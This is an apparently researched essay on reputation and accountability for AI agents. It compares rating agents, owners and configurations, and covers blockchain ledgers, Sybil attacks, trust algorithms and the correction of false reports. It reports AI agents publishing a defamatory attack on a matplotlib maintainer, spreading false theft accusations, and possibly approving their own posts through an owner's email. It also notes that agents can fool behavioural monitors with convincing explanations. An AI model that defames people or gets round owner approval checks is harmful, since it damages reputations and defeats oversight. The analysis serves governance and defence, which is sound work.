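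Suppose an owner may have made an ordinary change of model, from one that made mistakes in 1% of jobs to a cheaper one that makes them in 20%. A customer who thinks there is a 10% chance of this switch should expect mistakes in 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.9%, of jobs. The record is still informative, but the expected error rate is almost three times the recorded one, and another thousand ratings of the old model would not lower it.

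Hu and colleagues expect better training to make personas steadier, but point out that it cannot stop an owner from replacing the model. They also doubt that models that keep learning after release would solve the problem. Such models might remember more, but their behaviour would keep changing.

An agent's record may lose more value when a customer hires the agent for unfamiliar work than when its owner swaps one current model for another of similar quality. In the incidents that Wang and colleagues rebuilt, harm depended far more on the situation than on the model.

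*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a separate reputation record for each kind of work an agent does. In its example, one agent has completed 500 debugging jobs with a 92% success rate, measured by automated tests. Another has completed only 50, with an 88% success rate, but has also done 30 security audits with an 85% success rate, all reviewed by experts by hand. When a customer needs an audit of software that handles $10 million, the system ignores the debugging records and favours the second agent. The first agent has done only ten audits, all checked by automatic scanners, so it would have to put up more collateral or lose the job.

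This would also make it harder to build a record quickly from thousands of trivial jobs and then abuse it in a valuable one, which Hu and colleagues call "speed washing". But Chishti and colleagues report no experiment testing their design, and their records would not show that the second agent's owner had replaced its model since the last audit.

### Firms and sealed configurations

A restaurant can change its chef, menu and suppliers and keep its reviews. Diners still find the reviews useful, mostly because the owner wants to keep them good and so chooses the next chef carefully. Hu and colleagues answer that a firm's reputation ultimately rests on human bodies, since shareholders lose money, executives face prosecution and employees lose their jobs. That is true, but it weakens their case, because it means that a record can attach to something with replaceable parts as long as whoever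 chooses the parts loses out when the record suffers. The invoice agent's owner is in that position.

A restaurant's regulars notice new staff and a new menu, but the invoice agent's customers see no change when its owner switches models. The agent's ratings are therefore better evidence of how carefully the owner chooses and tests models than of how the current model will behave. This is another reason to attach the main record to the owner, which would also let a careful owner's new agent start with some trust. Customers would also need a record for each kind of work, because an honest owner can still run an agent that is bad at audits.

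Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose a legal version of this idea, the "algorithmic corporation". Humans would own it and AI systems would run it, and it could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Hu and colleagues view the proposal favourably, as a complement to their own argument, because the law would create a lasting subject where the software doesn't provide one.

How stable does the agent itself need to be? Hu and colleagues cite an identifiability score of 0.0 from *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) as direct evidence that agents lack a persistent identity. That work judges identity from outputs such as answers to questions, which small changes of wording can alter. The invoice agent's customers need it to pay the right suppliers, and it might do so reliably while describing itself differently every day. *Position* (2025), which urges researchers to stop treating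 language-model agents as normal agents, argues that an observer should be able to recognise an agent by its behaviour from one session to the next, but that how much must stay the same depends on the context.

Hu and colleagues propose restoring some continuity by cryptographically binding an agent's name to its configuration. Any change to the model, instructions, tools or memory would trigger a new evaluation and reset the record. It is hard to decide what should count as a change. An OpenClaw agent can write to its memory every day, so if memory changes counted, the record might never contain more than a day's ratings. Excluding memory would avoid this, but then a planted memory would not trigger a new evaluation. Hu and colleagues leave this question open. Earlier in the paper, they describe an identity that reflects every such change in real time as "not realistically achievable", which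 counts against the strictest version of their proposal.

A full reset would also discourage owners from installing a safer model, because they would lose their ratings. It seems better to mark the date of the change and keep showing the old ratings, but give them less weight until new ones come in.

Even perfect verification of an agent's files shows only what the owner installed. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) tests whether deployed agents recall, act on and protect an explicit "identity contract", including after authorised changes. In its trials across several models, agents left out some parts of the identity they were supposed to have. A platform that verified every file would therefore still need to monitor what the agent did.

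### The comparison with dissociative identity disorder

Hu and colleagues compare rating an agent to giving a credit score to someone with dissociative identity disorder, a condition in which a person has two or more distinct personality states and gaps in memory. Courts and legal scholars have not settled on how to assign responsibility in such cases. They have considered treating each personality as a separate person, treating the personalities as symptoms of one person's illness, and holding the body responsible whichever personality was in control.

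A rating system faces a similar choice. It could attach a bad rating to the configuration that did the job, to the named agent, or to the owner who ran it. Most current proposals attach it to the named agent without justifying that choice.

Hu and colleagues find that agents lack continuity of memory, character and body, the three grounds they consider for holding one personality responsible for another's acts. They argue that if courts cannot settle this question for humans, it must be even harder to settle for agents.

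It need not be. Criminal courts struggle with the disorder largely because guilt depends on what the accused knew and intended, which a lender or a rating system doesn't have to establish. People with the disorder have credit records, and lenders use them. An agent also differs from a patient in that somebody chooses to change it. The invoice agent's owner replaced its model to save money, and a platform can require owners to disclose such changes.

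The same point weakens their reply to the objection that human identity is fluid too. They answer that nobody can copy a person for free, reset them to an earlier state or silently replace them under the same name. But the one who does these things to an agent is usually its owner, a person with a continuous identity.

Hu and colleagues deny that the analogy trivialises suffering, saying that they compare problems of governance, not experiences. But the credit example still unfairly implies, without evidence, that people with the disorder are poor credit risks.

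### Does a bad rating have to hurt the agent?

Hu and colleagues write that "exclusion must hurt", because a punishment that changes nothing inside the offender cannot deter it. They ask readers to imagine a "virtual jail", in which someone writes into an agent's context that it has served time for misconduct. The agent may produce remorseful text and promise to do better, but it loses the lesson when its context resets. Confining the agent doesn't work either, because its owner can start an identical copy within seconds.

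These are good reasons not to punish software, but reputation can work without punishing it. Hu and colleagues support their observability condition with Nowak and Sigmund's model, in which the players have no feelings. A bad reputation only has to cause a loss for whoever can change the agent's behaviour. If the invoice agent earns its owner $500 a month and bad ratings halve that, the owner has a reason to bring back the old model.

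Hu and colleagues accept that holding the owner accountable works for agents with an identifiable owner, but they expect such agents to become less typical. As agents delegate to other agents, the human at the start of the chain understands and controls less of what happens, and may simply take the blame. Some agents will have no owner at all, such as those that other agents create or those that control their own cryptocurrency wallets.

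Their prediction may be right, but they support it with examples rather than a count. One rough indication comes from Moltbook, where Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, collected data on 148,335 agents and found an owner's X account for only 35% of them. They merged ten datasets, not all of which recorded owners, so the true share may be higher.

The need for money can constrain even an ownerless agent to some extent. An agent that pays for its own server stops running when its wallet is empty, whether or not it feels the loss. But whoever launched it can launch another, so a platform that wants to rely on ratings has good reason to require a verified owner or a deposit first.

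### Agents that know someone is keeping score

Agents might also respond to ratings themselves, and several researchers have tested this.

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models in single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if both cooperate. The researchers told the model in half of the rounds that future opponents would see its choice, and in the other half that its choice was anonymous. Publicity raised cooperation by 11.6 percentage points in models trained to reason at length before answering, and by 3.9 points in ordinary chat models. Opponents' records had a larger effect. Reasoning models cooperated 53 points more often with well-rated opponents than with badly rated ones, and chat models 37 points more often. When their choices were anonymous, the reasoning models sometimes cheated an opponent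 with the highest possible score more often than one with the next highest.

Publicity had a much larger effect in longer games. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) told agents running on eight models to maximise their own long-term gains. In each round one agent could help another at a cost to itself, and no two agents met twice. Without public reports, the four reasoning models never helped. When recipients could describe a donor's conduct to the whole group, these models helped in 69% to 100% of rounds. When the researchers told them in advance which round would be the last, they again mostly refused to help, as theory predicts for selfish players.

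This contradicts the claim that a model with fixed weights cannot be deterred by future punishment. The models learned nothing permanent, but they could infer from the prompt that refusing would leave them worse off later. However, the researchers had supplied much of what Hu and colleagues say agents lack, including a stable name, a memory and an explicit instruction to care about the future. An owner could supply these or leave them out.

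*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a broader comparison, gives less encouraging results for reputation. The study had six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, play four games of this kind and told each to maximise its own points. Scores run from 0%, where everyone cheats, to 100%, where everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| No arrangement | 7% |
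| Reputation, with records of partners and their past partners | 23% |
| Reputation, with partners' records only | 32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that plays for those who delegate to it | 70% |
| Contracts with automatic payments | 80% |

In theory, players could reach full cooperation under nearly all of these arrangements, so the gaps come mostly from how the models played. Adding records of past partners made things worse, even though they should help a player tell a justified refusal from an unjustified one. Under reputation, the models also cooperated more when another round was less likely, the opposite of what concern for their future standing would produce. None of the six models is among the strongest as of December 2026, and newer ones may handle long records better.

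The table only partly supports the view that prior rules work better than later sanctions. The mediator fits that view, because an agent that delegates to it gives up the chance to cheat. Contracts combine the two approaches, since the players agree on them beforehand but the payment follows the act, as a penalty does. Contracts may do better than reputation because the payment is certain, whereas a bad record matters only if a later partner reads it and acts on it.

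Outside the laboratory, the evidence comes mainly from Moltbook, and it conflicts. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, compared each agent's next ten posts with the best- and worst-scoring of its previous ten. By shuffling the scores, they found that the new posts were no closer to the popular ones than chance would predict. Feng and colleagues found that 71% of 9,214 agents moved away from their stated persona after their most popular post. They attribute this to the reward, but they also found a general drift from personas during agents' first week, and they did not shuffle the scores to separate the two effects.

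Moltbook was also a poor place to look for an effect. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that 54% of posts there received no upvotes and 99.1% received no downvotes, so most agents got hardly any feedback to respond to. A low score also didn't cost an owner money, and the threat of losing money is mainly how reputation would discipline the invoice agent.

### Rules for an agent nobody can inspect

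Hu and colleagues want platforms to monitor agents instead of trusting them. Besides binding names to configurations, they propose checking an agent's actions against a declared specification as it works, and automatically restricting or stopping it when it deviates. They also warn that ratings can cause harm, because customers give riskier jobs to highly rated agents and regulators may mistake a rating system for real control.

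Most platforms cannot do all of this. A website doesn't see the agent's instructions or memory, and often doesn't see which model it runs on. The owner may never have declared a specification. The site can still limit what any visitor does on its own pages. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, suggests two useful tests for a task: how easily someone can verify the result and whether anyone can undo it. These tests lead to quite different rules when applied to cases from earlier sections.

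| Action | Can the site check it? | Can anyone undo it? | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim a refund | Yes, against the order | Usually | Pay small claims at once and review large ones |
| Delete a database | It sees the command but not the owner's intention | Only if a copy survives | Delay the deletion |
| Propose a code change | Partly, by running tests | Usually | Require a maintainer's approval |
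| Accuse a named person in public | Rarely | Not once people have read it | Hold the post until the owner confirms it |

The first three rules don't depend on who or what sent the request, so an agent gains nothing by hiding that it is an agent. The fourth is much harder to apply, because the site must recognise accusations and reach the owner through a channel the agent doesn't control. An agent with access to its owner's email, for example, could approve its own post.

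Monitoring agents also reduces their owners' privacy, since an agent's searches and letters reveal a lot about its owner's life. Hu and colleagues argue that monitoring agents differs from monitoring people, because agents have no privacy interests and monitors would check compliance, not the content of human conversations. But a monitor has to read a message to check it for libel.

Platforms would probably still want ratings to decide how strict to be. Holding every post for review would make a site unusable, and a sensible moderator would be quicker to hold posts from an owner whose agents had libelled people than from one with years of clean conduct. Chishti and colleagues' system gives agents with good records wider access and checks doubtful ones more closely. A rating used this way doesn't have to influence the agent at all, and a mistaken one does less damage because the limits on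 dangerous actions apply to everyone.

None of these rules would apply to an agent's own blog, where the attack on the matplotlib maintainer appeared. An approval step in the agent's software works only if the owner leaves it on.

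## How reputational effects spread between agents, people and platforms

A site that catches an agent misbehaving can restrict it there, but other sites won't know about it unless someone passes the judgement on. *Reputation propagation* is the spread of a judgement about an agent or person to parties who did not witness the conduct. It allows a shop that was cheated to protect many others, but false accusations can spread just as far.

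### Whose reputation changes

Suppose the agent that pays invoices for small firms sends $4,000 to a forger. The customer gives it a bad rating, and a second marketplace where the agent also looks for work copies the rating, even though the agent has done nothing wrong there. Most designers of reputation systems have this effect in mind, and it depends on both marketplaces recognising the same agent.

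Customers may also think less of parties uninvolved in the invoice, such as the owner's other agents, the model provider, or every agent that runs on the same model. How reasonable this is depends on what those parties share. An owner who was careless with one agent's settings was probably careless with the others. A shared model is weaker evidence, since Wang and colleagues found that harm depends mostly on the situation. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent may also lose standing unfairly for faithfully carrying out a user's malicious order, and they want audits to separate an agent's own failures from bad instructions. An auditor would need the owner's logs to do that.

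An agent's statements can harm a person, even one with no record in any reputation system. The matplotlib agent's post did so, and a false accusation of theft would harm a tour guide. The guide would have to keep his name, whereas an agent's owner can rename it.

Agents can also pass judgements to one another. In the laboratory trial, one agent's warning about a probing researcher protected a second agent, but an agent listed Ash as a thief without ever having met it. If the hotels' booking agents save the accusation against the guide to memory, he could lose work months later without anyone at the hotels having read it.

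### How a rating reaches another platform

The simplest channel is a *central registry*. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes a working one called Cairn, which collects ratings of data sources, software tools and agents. An agent looks up a tool, uses it, then submits a score between 0 (harmful) and 1 (flawless), with optional reasons. Cairn groups reports about the same service by ignoring superficial differences between web addresses. Earlier registries of this kind failed for lack of raters, so Chard and colleagues also wrote an add-on for Anthropic's coding agent that has a small language model write the ratings.

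Cairn's score depends on both the content and the amount of the evidence. Each agent starts with a good count of 1 and a bad count of 1. A rating of *s* adds *s* to the good count and 1 − *s* to the bad count, and the average is the good count divided by the total. Confidence is *n*/(*n* + 3), where *n* is the amount of evidence. The published score combines the average, weighted by confidence, with a neutral 0.5, weighted by 1 minus confidence.

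If a new agent gets one rating of 0, its average is 1/3 and its confidence is 1/4. Its score is therefore 1/4 × 1/3 + 3/4 × 1/2, or about 0.46, so a single bad rating does little damage. An agent with no ratings scores 0.5 with a confidence of 0, so other agents can tell it apart from a mediocre one.

*Signed credentials* need no central registry, because the agent carries them. In the version that Tomašev and colleagues call a web of trust, other agents or an industry body sign statements about particular skills, such as translating legal documents. But the agent's owner decides which credentials to show. Xu proposes negative credentials, which record misconduct, but no owner has a reason to present one. Somebody would have to publish them in a registry where others could look them up.

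A *public ledger* is a shared record that no single company can alter. Chishti and colleagues prefer one because the operator of an ordinary log could delete chosen entries, even if every entry were signed. They would put only short cryptographic fingerprints of the evidence on a blockchain and store the bulky evidence itself elsewhere. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a tamper-proof history can still mislead, since an agent can build a perfect record by accepting only easy jobs.

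The paper's comparison of reputation models includes ledgers, webs of trust and *behavioural metrics*, which score how an agent worked as well as what it delivered. Under these metrics, an agent that finished a task by a dangerous method could receive a lower score. But the score would depend partly on how clearly the agent explained its work, and the paper acknowledges that a model's written reasoning does not always match what happens inside it. An agent that worked badly could therefore still score well if its explanation was convincing.

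*Messages and shared memory* need no special system. One agent messages another or writes to a file that both can read. This is quick, but the recipient usually gets a conclusion without the evidence for it.

### ERC-8004 in practice

The biggest trial of an open ledger so far is ERC-8004, the Ethereum standard under which customers can attach feedback to an agent's entry. It has an identity registry, a reputation registry, and a validation registry for independent checks of an agent's work. For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every identity and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026 and found more than 170,000 registered agents and 150,000 ratings, but no working validation registry.

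Most of the agents were placeholders. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description and at least one live service.

The ratings have no common scale. Some customers on Ethereum apparently scored agents out of 5 and others out of 100, both under the label "review", so a score of 4 could be very good or very bad. Other entries in the same field record revenue or response times. Even an honest entry can therefore mislead a platform that assumes a different scale.

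On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of ratings included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Reviewers might have hired the agents without attaching proof, so Xiong and colleagues checked payment histories on Base. They found that 93.8% of reviewers there had never sent the kind of payment they would have used to hire an agent.

The reputation contract also accepts almost any number as a rating. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have reduced that average to zero. Software could prevent this by ignoring values outside 0 to 100, but one extra rating of 100 was still enough to raise the median agent's average to 90. Submitting that rating cost about a quarter of a cent on Base and 5.5 cents on Ethereum.

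Xiong and colleagues flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as coordinated because their accounts received their first funds from a common source. Shared funding is circumstantial evidence, but the largest groups also gave the same scores and labels to long lists of agents. Without the flagged reviewers' ratings, 87% of the rated agents on Base would have no ratings.

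The standard warns against using the raw average score, and customers are meant to choose which reviewers to count. This would require a system for rating reviewers, which nobody has built yet. *AgentValve* (2026) identifies a risk for a buyer's agent that turns the score directly into a payment decision, because nothing in the reputation registry limits how much the agent could lose.

Each identity is also a token that its owner can transfer, so an owner could sell a well-rated agent's name.

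### Trust along a chain

Counting every reviewer equally makes fake reviews effective. A platform can instead give more weight to parties it already trusts, and to the parties those parties trust. *Survey on social reputation mechanisms* (2022) describes this as a trust graph, a network of arrows, each with a number for how much one party trusts another. Suppose A trusts B at 0.9, B trusts C at 0.8, and A has never dealt with C. A simple rule multiplies the numbers and gives A a trust of 0.72 in C. Under this rule, trust falls as the chain gets longer, and five links at 0.9 each give only 0.59.

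Multiplying trust scores is only sound if someone who does good work also judges others well. A's 0.9 for B may reflect B's skill at paying invoices, which is little evidence that B judges C well. A low product doesn't necessarily mean that C is bad, either. If A trusts B at only 0.1 and B trusts C at 0.8, the rule gives C 0.08 because A has little reason to rely on B's opinion.

Tomašev and colleagues address the difference between doing work well and judging others' work well in chains of delegation. When A hires B and B hires C, A often cannot watch C. In their scheme, B therefore signs a report on C's work, and a third party certifies that B's checks are sound. A's score for B could then measure how well B checks others' work, which A needs to know when deciding how far to trust B's report on C.

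*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, by Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, extends the idea to a whole network. They designed the algorithm for file-sharing networks in which some users offered fake files. Each participant counts its good downloads from every other participant, subtracts the bad ones, and treats a negative result as zero. It then divides each result by the sum of all its results, so the trust it gives out always adds up to 1. This limits the total trust a dishonest participant can give out, although it can still give that trust to the wrong participants.

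Suppose A gives B a trust score of 0.6 and D a score of 0.4. B gives C a score of 0.5, and D gives C 0.1. A's trust in C is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34. B's opinion counts for more than D's because A trusts B more.

A can also ask the contacts of its contacts, and theirs in turn. If everyone does this for long enough, they all arrive at the same list of scores. Each participant's score is the total trust it receives from the others, with every report weighted by the reporter's own score. This gives *t* = *C*ᵀ*t*, where *C* is the table of who trusts whom and *t* is the list of scores. *t* is therefore an eigenvector of *C*ᵀ, hence the name. In a simulated network of 1,000 participants, the scores settled in fewer than ten rounds.

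One drawback is that the reporting party gives zero both to a participant with a bad record and to one with no record. The scores are also only relative, so the best participant in a poor network still looks good.

A group of liars who trust only each other is a bigger problem. Kamvar and colleagues imagine a visitor who moves from participant to participant, usually following the strongest trust. A participant's score is the share of time the visitor spends there. If the visitor entered the group of liars, it would never leave, and the liars' scores would grow at everyone else's expense. EigenTrust therefore sends the visitor back, with a fixed probability at each step, to a few participants that the network's designers trust in advance. Kamvar and colleagues report that EigenTrust greatly reduced fake downloads in simulations, even when 70% of participants were colluding. The method depends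 on none of the pre-trusted participants belonging to the group of liars, so an open network still needs somebody to choose them well.

### Sixteen fake customers

In a *Sybil attack*, one party creates many false identities to gain influence over a system that counts identities. Suppose four honest customers give the invoice agent an average of 2 out of 5. Its owner then sets up sixteen fake customers that each give it a 5, which raises the average to (4 × 2 + 16 × 5) / 20, or 4.4. At the typical price on Base, the sixteen ratings would cost about four cents.

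Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median instead of the average. This protects against a few extreme values but not against this attack, because sixteen of the twenty ratings are 5s, so the median is 5. If a platform could tell that all sixteen came from one owner and counted them as one rating, the average would be 2.6, but that requires checking identities. According to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026), John Douceur showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, nobody can prevent Sybil attacks except under unrealistic assumptions.

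Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved in 2005 that a large class of reputation formulas cannot make fake identities useless. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, states the theorem as saying that no reputation formula is both symmetric and rank-sybilproof. A formula is *symmetric* if, as Traupman puts it, reputations do not change when the participants are relabelled. It therefore uses only the pattern of who trusts whom and gives nobody a special position. A formula is *rank-sybilproof* if no participant can use extra identities to overtake someone who would otherwise rank higher. The theorem holds even if the attacker may add only one identity. It does not cover trivial formulas, such as one that gives everyone the same score.

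An attacker who can create unlimited identities can build a complete copy of the honest network out of fake participants, with the same trust between them, even if nobody trusts the attacker. The pattern of trust around the fake version of the highest-scoring participant is then identical to the pattern around the real one. A symmetric formula scores participants only by this pattern, so it must give both the same score, and the attacker ties for first place without having done any work.

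The theorem concerns only global scores, which are the same whoever asks, as Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) point out in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*. A formula can avoid this limit by giving up symmetry and calculating every score from the position of the participant who is asking. Copying the network then doesn't help an attacker, because no trust leads from that participant into the copy.

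One such formula is *maximum flow*. It treats each trust relation as a water pipe, with stronger trust making a wider pipe. A's trust in C is the most water that could flow from A to C through all the pipes. An attacker can add any number of wide pipes between its own identities, but the flow that reaches them is still limited by the pipes from honest participants.

Loiseau notes that maximum flow is *value-sybilproof*, meaning that fake identities can't raise the attacker's own score. It is not rank-sybilproof, although Stannat and colleagues describe it as both. An attacker on the route to a rival can push the rival's score below its own by withdrawing its trust. The PathRank formula, which ranks participants by single paths from the asker, is both value-sybilproof and rank-sybilproof.

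A reputation system can pass these tests and still reward extra identities. If an attacker has earned a score of 10 under maximum flow, it can place a hundred fake identities behind its real one, and each of them can also score 10. If a score of 10 earns a favour, the fake identities can collect a hundred favours. Stannat and colleagues therefore use a stricter test, which measures the total gained by all of an attacker's identities. Giving up symmetry is also not enough by itself. They note that a version of Google's PageRank that starts from the asker can still be exploited this way.

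The drawback of personal scores is that newcomers and regulators no longer have a single public ranking to consult. Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) conjecture in *MeritRank* that a reputation system cannot be generalisable, free of trusted parties and resistant to Sybil attacks all at once.

### Payments as recommendations

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests maximum flow on real purchases by agents. It draws on 66 million payments made through x402, a system that lets software pay for web services automatically. The payments totaled $6.1 million over 157 days, with a median of one cent. The method treats a payment as a recommendation and needs no ratings.

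Suppose a buyer has paid $4 to a translation service. Another customer has paid $8 to the same service and $8 to a map service that the buyer has never used. In the simplest version, the buyer's trust in the map service equals the most that can flow through this chain of payments, which is $4. To gain the same trust, a fraudulent map service would need fake customers who spend real money at the honest translation service. Their payments to the fraudulent service cost almost nothing, because the fraudster keeps the money. Ramji and colleagues prove that an attacker who spends *m* dollars at honest services can gain a score of at most *m*, however many identities it creates.

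The simplest version often left several services tied for first, so the team also tested looser versions that keep this guarantee. For 813 buyers who later paid a new service, they checked whether each formula had ranked that service first for that buyer.

| Formula | Correct first choice | Cost of topping all 813 lists |
|---|---|---|
| Count all of a service's customers | 3.7% | $217,539 |
| Count customers who share a service with the buyer | 23.2% | $358 |
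| Maximum flow, simplest version | 4.8% | $4,673 |
| Maximum flow, loosest version | 22.8% | $8,259 |

The loosest version is almost as accurate as counting shared customers and costs 23 times as much to manipulate. The $8,259 is a fifth of what the 813 buyers had spent in total. Counting all customers looks safest in the table only because one service had a very large lead. Reaching the top 25 on every list would have cost $310.

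The results show that a ranking can resist fake customers with little loss of accuracy, but not that the top-ranked service is any good. A single payment counts as a recommendation even if the customer got nothing for it, and about half of all pairs of buyer and service had only one payment between them. The proof also assumes that the attacker controls none of the services the buyer already uses, but a fraudster could first run a decent, cheap service and then use it to promote a worse one. A new service has no score until someone who uses one of the same services as the buyer tries it.

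### Gossip and ratings among agents

Researchers have also studied agents that talk about each other in ordinary language. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) describes RepuNet, a system in which each agent assesses after every encounter how satisfied it is with the other agent's behaviour. It then decides whether to gossip and, if so, picks a listener from its record of past relationships. Agents can also cut off partners with poor reputations.

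Zhu and colleagues found that reasoning models began helping one another once recipients could report on donors. The researchers criticise RepuNet for including some altruistic agents from the start. They make a similar point about an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, in which cooperation emerged over generations of agents but depended on favourable initial conditions. The agents Zhu and colleagues used were all selfish, which makes their result more relevant to a market. They also argue that gossip can carry context that a low score leaves out, such as the fact that an agent refused a job because the request was fraudulent.

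Chard and colleagues tested how Cairn's scoring handles false reports by simulating agents that followed fixed rules, such as always rating everyone else 0. The agents that gave only 0s did little damage until they approached half the group, when the system began to mark almost every honest agent as bad. It therefore matters how easily identities can be created, because someone who can create enough of them can form a majority alone. Cairn requires a key before anyone can submit ratings, but Chard and colleagues still call such "Sybil attacks" a fundamental threat.

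In the same simulations, the system identified liars almost perfectly when agents chose partners at random, but hardly at all when agents refused to deal with anyone who scored below a cut-off. In the second case, the F1 score, which combines missed liars and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, fell to 0.07. Nobody dealt with the low-scoring agents any more, so the system lacked the evidence to confirm whether they were liars. An honest agent that falls below the cut-off by mistake cannot prove itself either, because it gets no jobs.

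Chard and colleagues also had a language model rate three comments by each of 5,000 active agents on Moltbook. The average rating was above 0.65 for 73% of the agents and below 0.35 for 10%. The low-scoring agents mostly wrote low-effort or self-promotional comments, not malicious ones. A second model largely agreed with these ratings, although two models can make the same mistakes. The first model's ratings had practically no correlation with the agents' upvotes or with karma, Moltbook's measure of standing. Importing karma from Moltbook would therefore probably not help a marketplace judge whether an agent reasons well, still less whether it can be trusted to handle invoices.

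### Correcting a false report

Some reports are false because honest customers keep quiet. Loiseau explains that paying customers for reports that agree with other people's gives some of them a reason to lie. In his example, a good supplier satisfies 85% of its customers, a poor one satisfies 45%, and the two types are equally common. A disappointed customer should still expect a 54% chance that the next one will be satisfied, and would therefore do better to claim satisfaction if paid for agreement.

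*Peer prediction* pays people according to how well their reports predict someone else's. For example, a report of disappointment might imply a 54% chance that another customer is satisfied, while a report of satisfaction implies 71%. A disappointed customer believes the 54% figure, so an honest report gives the better forecast and earns more on average. But the method has another stable outcome, in which everyone always reports satisfaction, and colluding reviewers could easily settle on it.

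Once a false report is in circulation, the channel determines who can correct it.

| Channel | Who can correct it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Central registry | The registry's operator | Scores that others saved earlier |
| Signed credential | The issuer, by revoking it | Copies shown to anyone who doesn't check for revocation |
| ERC-8004 | The reviewer, by revoking it | The original entry, marked as revoked |
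| Messages and memory | Each recipient or its owner | Every copy that nobody traces |

ERC-8004 lets anyone reply to a rating, but the victim of a malicious rating cannot have it withdrawn. Chishti and colleagues include a field for disputes and reversals in every entry, so later readers would at least see that someone had challenged it. They leave open who would decide the dispute.

A registry of agents could adopt two rules from American credit reporting law, which requires credit bureaus to investigate an entry that a consumer disputes, normally within 30 days, and to drop most bad marks after seven years. The registry would need staff or independent reviewers to hear appeals, and requiring a deposit might discourage frivolous ones. Appeals would have to be cheap, because few owners would spend $500 to clear an agent that earns $50 a month.

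*Expiry* avoids the need for a judge. In Cairn, a rating loses half its weight every three days. By its formula, ten ratings of 0 would lower a new agent's score to 0.18. Without further ratings, the score would recover to 0.28 after three days and almost to 0.5 after a month. Fast expiry makes sense for a web service that fails and is working again a few days later. It is much too lenient for fraud, since a thief could wait a month for the score to recover. The expiry time should depend on what the report is about.

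Neither appeal nor expiry works properly if others keep old copies of a rating. Chard and colleagues found that anyone who had saved a Cairn score saw no recovery until the next rating arrived, and they advise agents to look up the current score each time. Platforms that share ratings could agree to do the same, or could keep a list of recipients so that they can send corrections to everyone who received the original accusation.

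### One registry or ten

With portable records, an honest agent that has worked well for years doesn't have to start again as a newcomer on every site, and a dishonest one can't cheat on one site and then move to the next with a clean record. Without portability, owners may also be stuck on the platform with the most ratings, because leaving would mean losing their agents' records.

A shared registry can spread one mistaken ban to every marketplace that relies on it. If ten marketplaces each judge agents independently and wrongly ban 2% of honest agents, an honest agent loses access to 0.2 marketplaces on average, and practically none are banned from all ten. If all ten rely on one registry with the same error rate, the average loss is still 0.2 marketplaces, but one honest agent in fifty is banned from all of them. The registry would have to be far more accurate than any single marketplace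 to justify that risk.

Automatic reactions to reputation changes would make mistakes more harmful. Tomašev and colleagues propose that when an agent's reputation suddenly drops, its access tokens should stop working at once along the whole chain of delegation. This could halt a real theft within seconds. On a ledger like ERC-8004, it would also let someone interrupt a competitor's business with one false rating that costs less than a cent. Tomašev and colleagues suggest damping the effect of reputation changes so that the market doesn't overreact. A sensible version would pause large payments while letting routine work continue.

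When platforms share an agent's records, they should also keep each kind of work separate, since an agent that codes well may not pay reliably. Other platforms need to know what the job was, who checked it and how, and whether anyone disputes the result. They can then apply their own threshold to that evidence. Tomašev and colleagues also separate evidence from decisions, defining reputation as a public history and trust as each customer's private decision. Marketplaces that read the same evidence can reach different decisions, though they will still share some mistakes.

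People need stronger protection than agents. Tomašev and colleagues expect humans in such markets to maintain reputations too, partly to prevent fraud. A bad entry in someone's record could then lock them out of ordinary services. It seems reasonable to require a human to review the evidence before any platform excludes a person because of a report from elsewhere, and to require the platform to tell that person who made the report.

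Such rules would help the tour guide only with hotels that keep a formal record of him. Most of the damage might come from notes that hotels' booking agents keep in memory. The travel company's logs would show which hotels its agent wrote to, but not which other agents the hotels' agents then told.

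## Security standards: what exists and what is missing

The hotels could trace the accusation against the tour guide if each booking agent saved it with a signed note of who sent it. Different companies made those agents, so the notes would help only if every agent wrote and read them in the same way. A *standard*, which is a published agreement on how to do something, would let agents whose owners are strangers check the same facts in the same way.

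A published standard also gives courts and insurers a starting point for working out what careful owners do. Courts need to know this to decide whether an owner was careless, and insurers need it to set a price. But an owner can't rely on common practice alone. In *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tug owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radio to pick up weather warnings, even though most tug companies did not supply one.

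People use the word "standard" for documents that differ widely in how binding they are. A *protocol* fixes the form of the messages between programs, and a program that departs from it usually can't connect. A *voluntary guideline* recommends a practice, such as giving each agent its own login, and an owner who ignores it may never notice any consequence. A *binding rule* carries a penalty, such as a fine under a statute or the loss of an account under a platform's terms. A guideline becomes binding once a law, contract or insurance policy requires it. Most of the work on agents' identity so far consists of protocols and voluntary guidelines.

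### Ten months of work at NIST

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes technical guidance that many companies follow, though few are required to. In February 2026, its AI centre launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. According to Paktiti's *Everything you should know about NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, the initiative combines industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research into security and identity.

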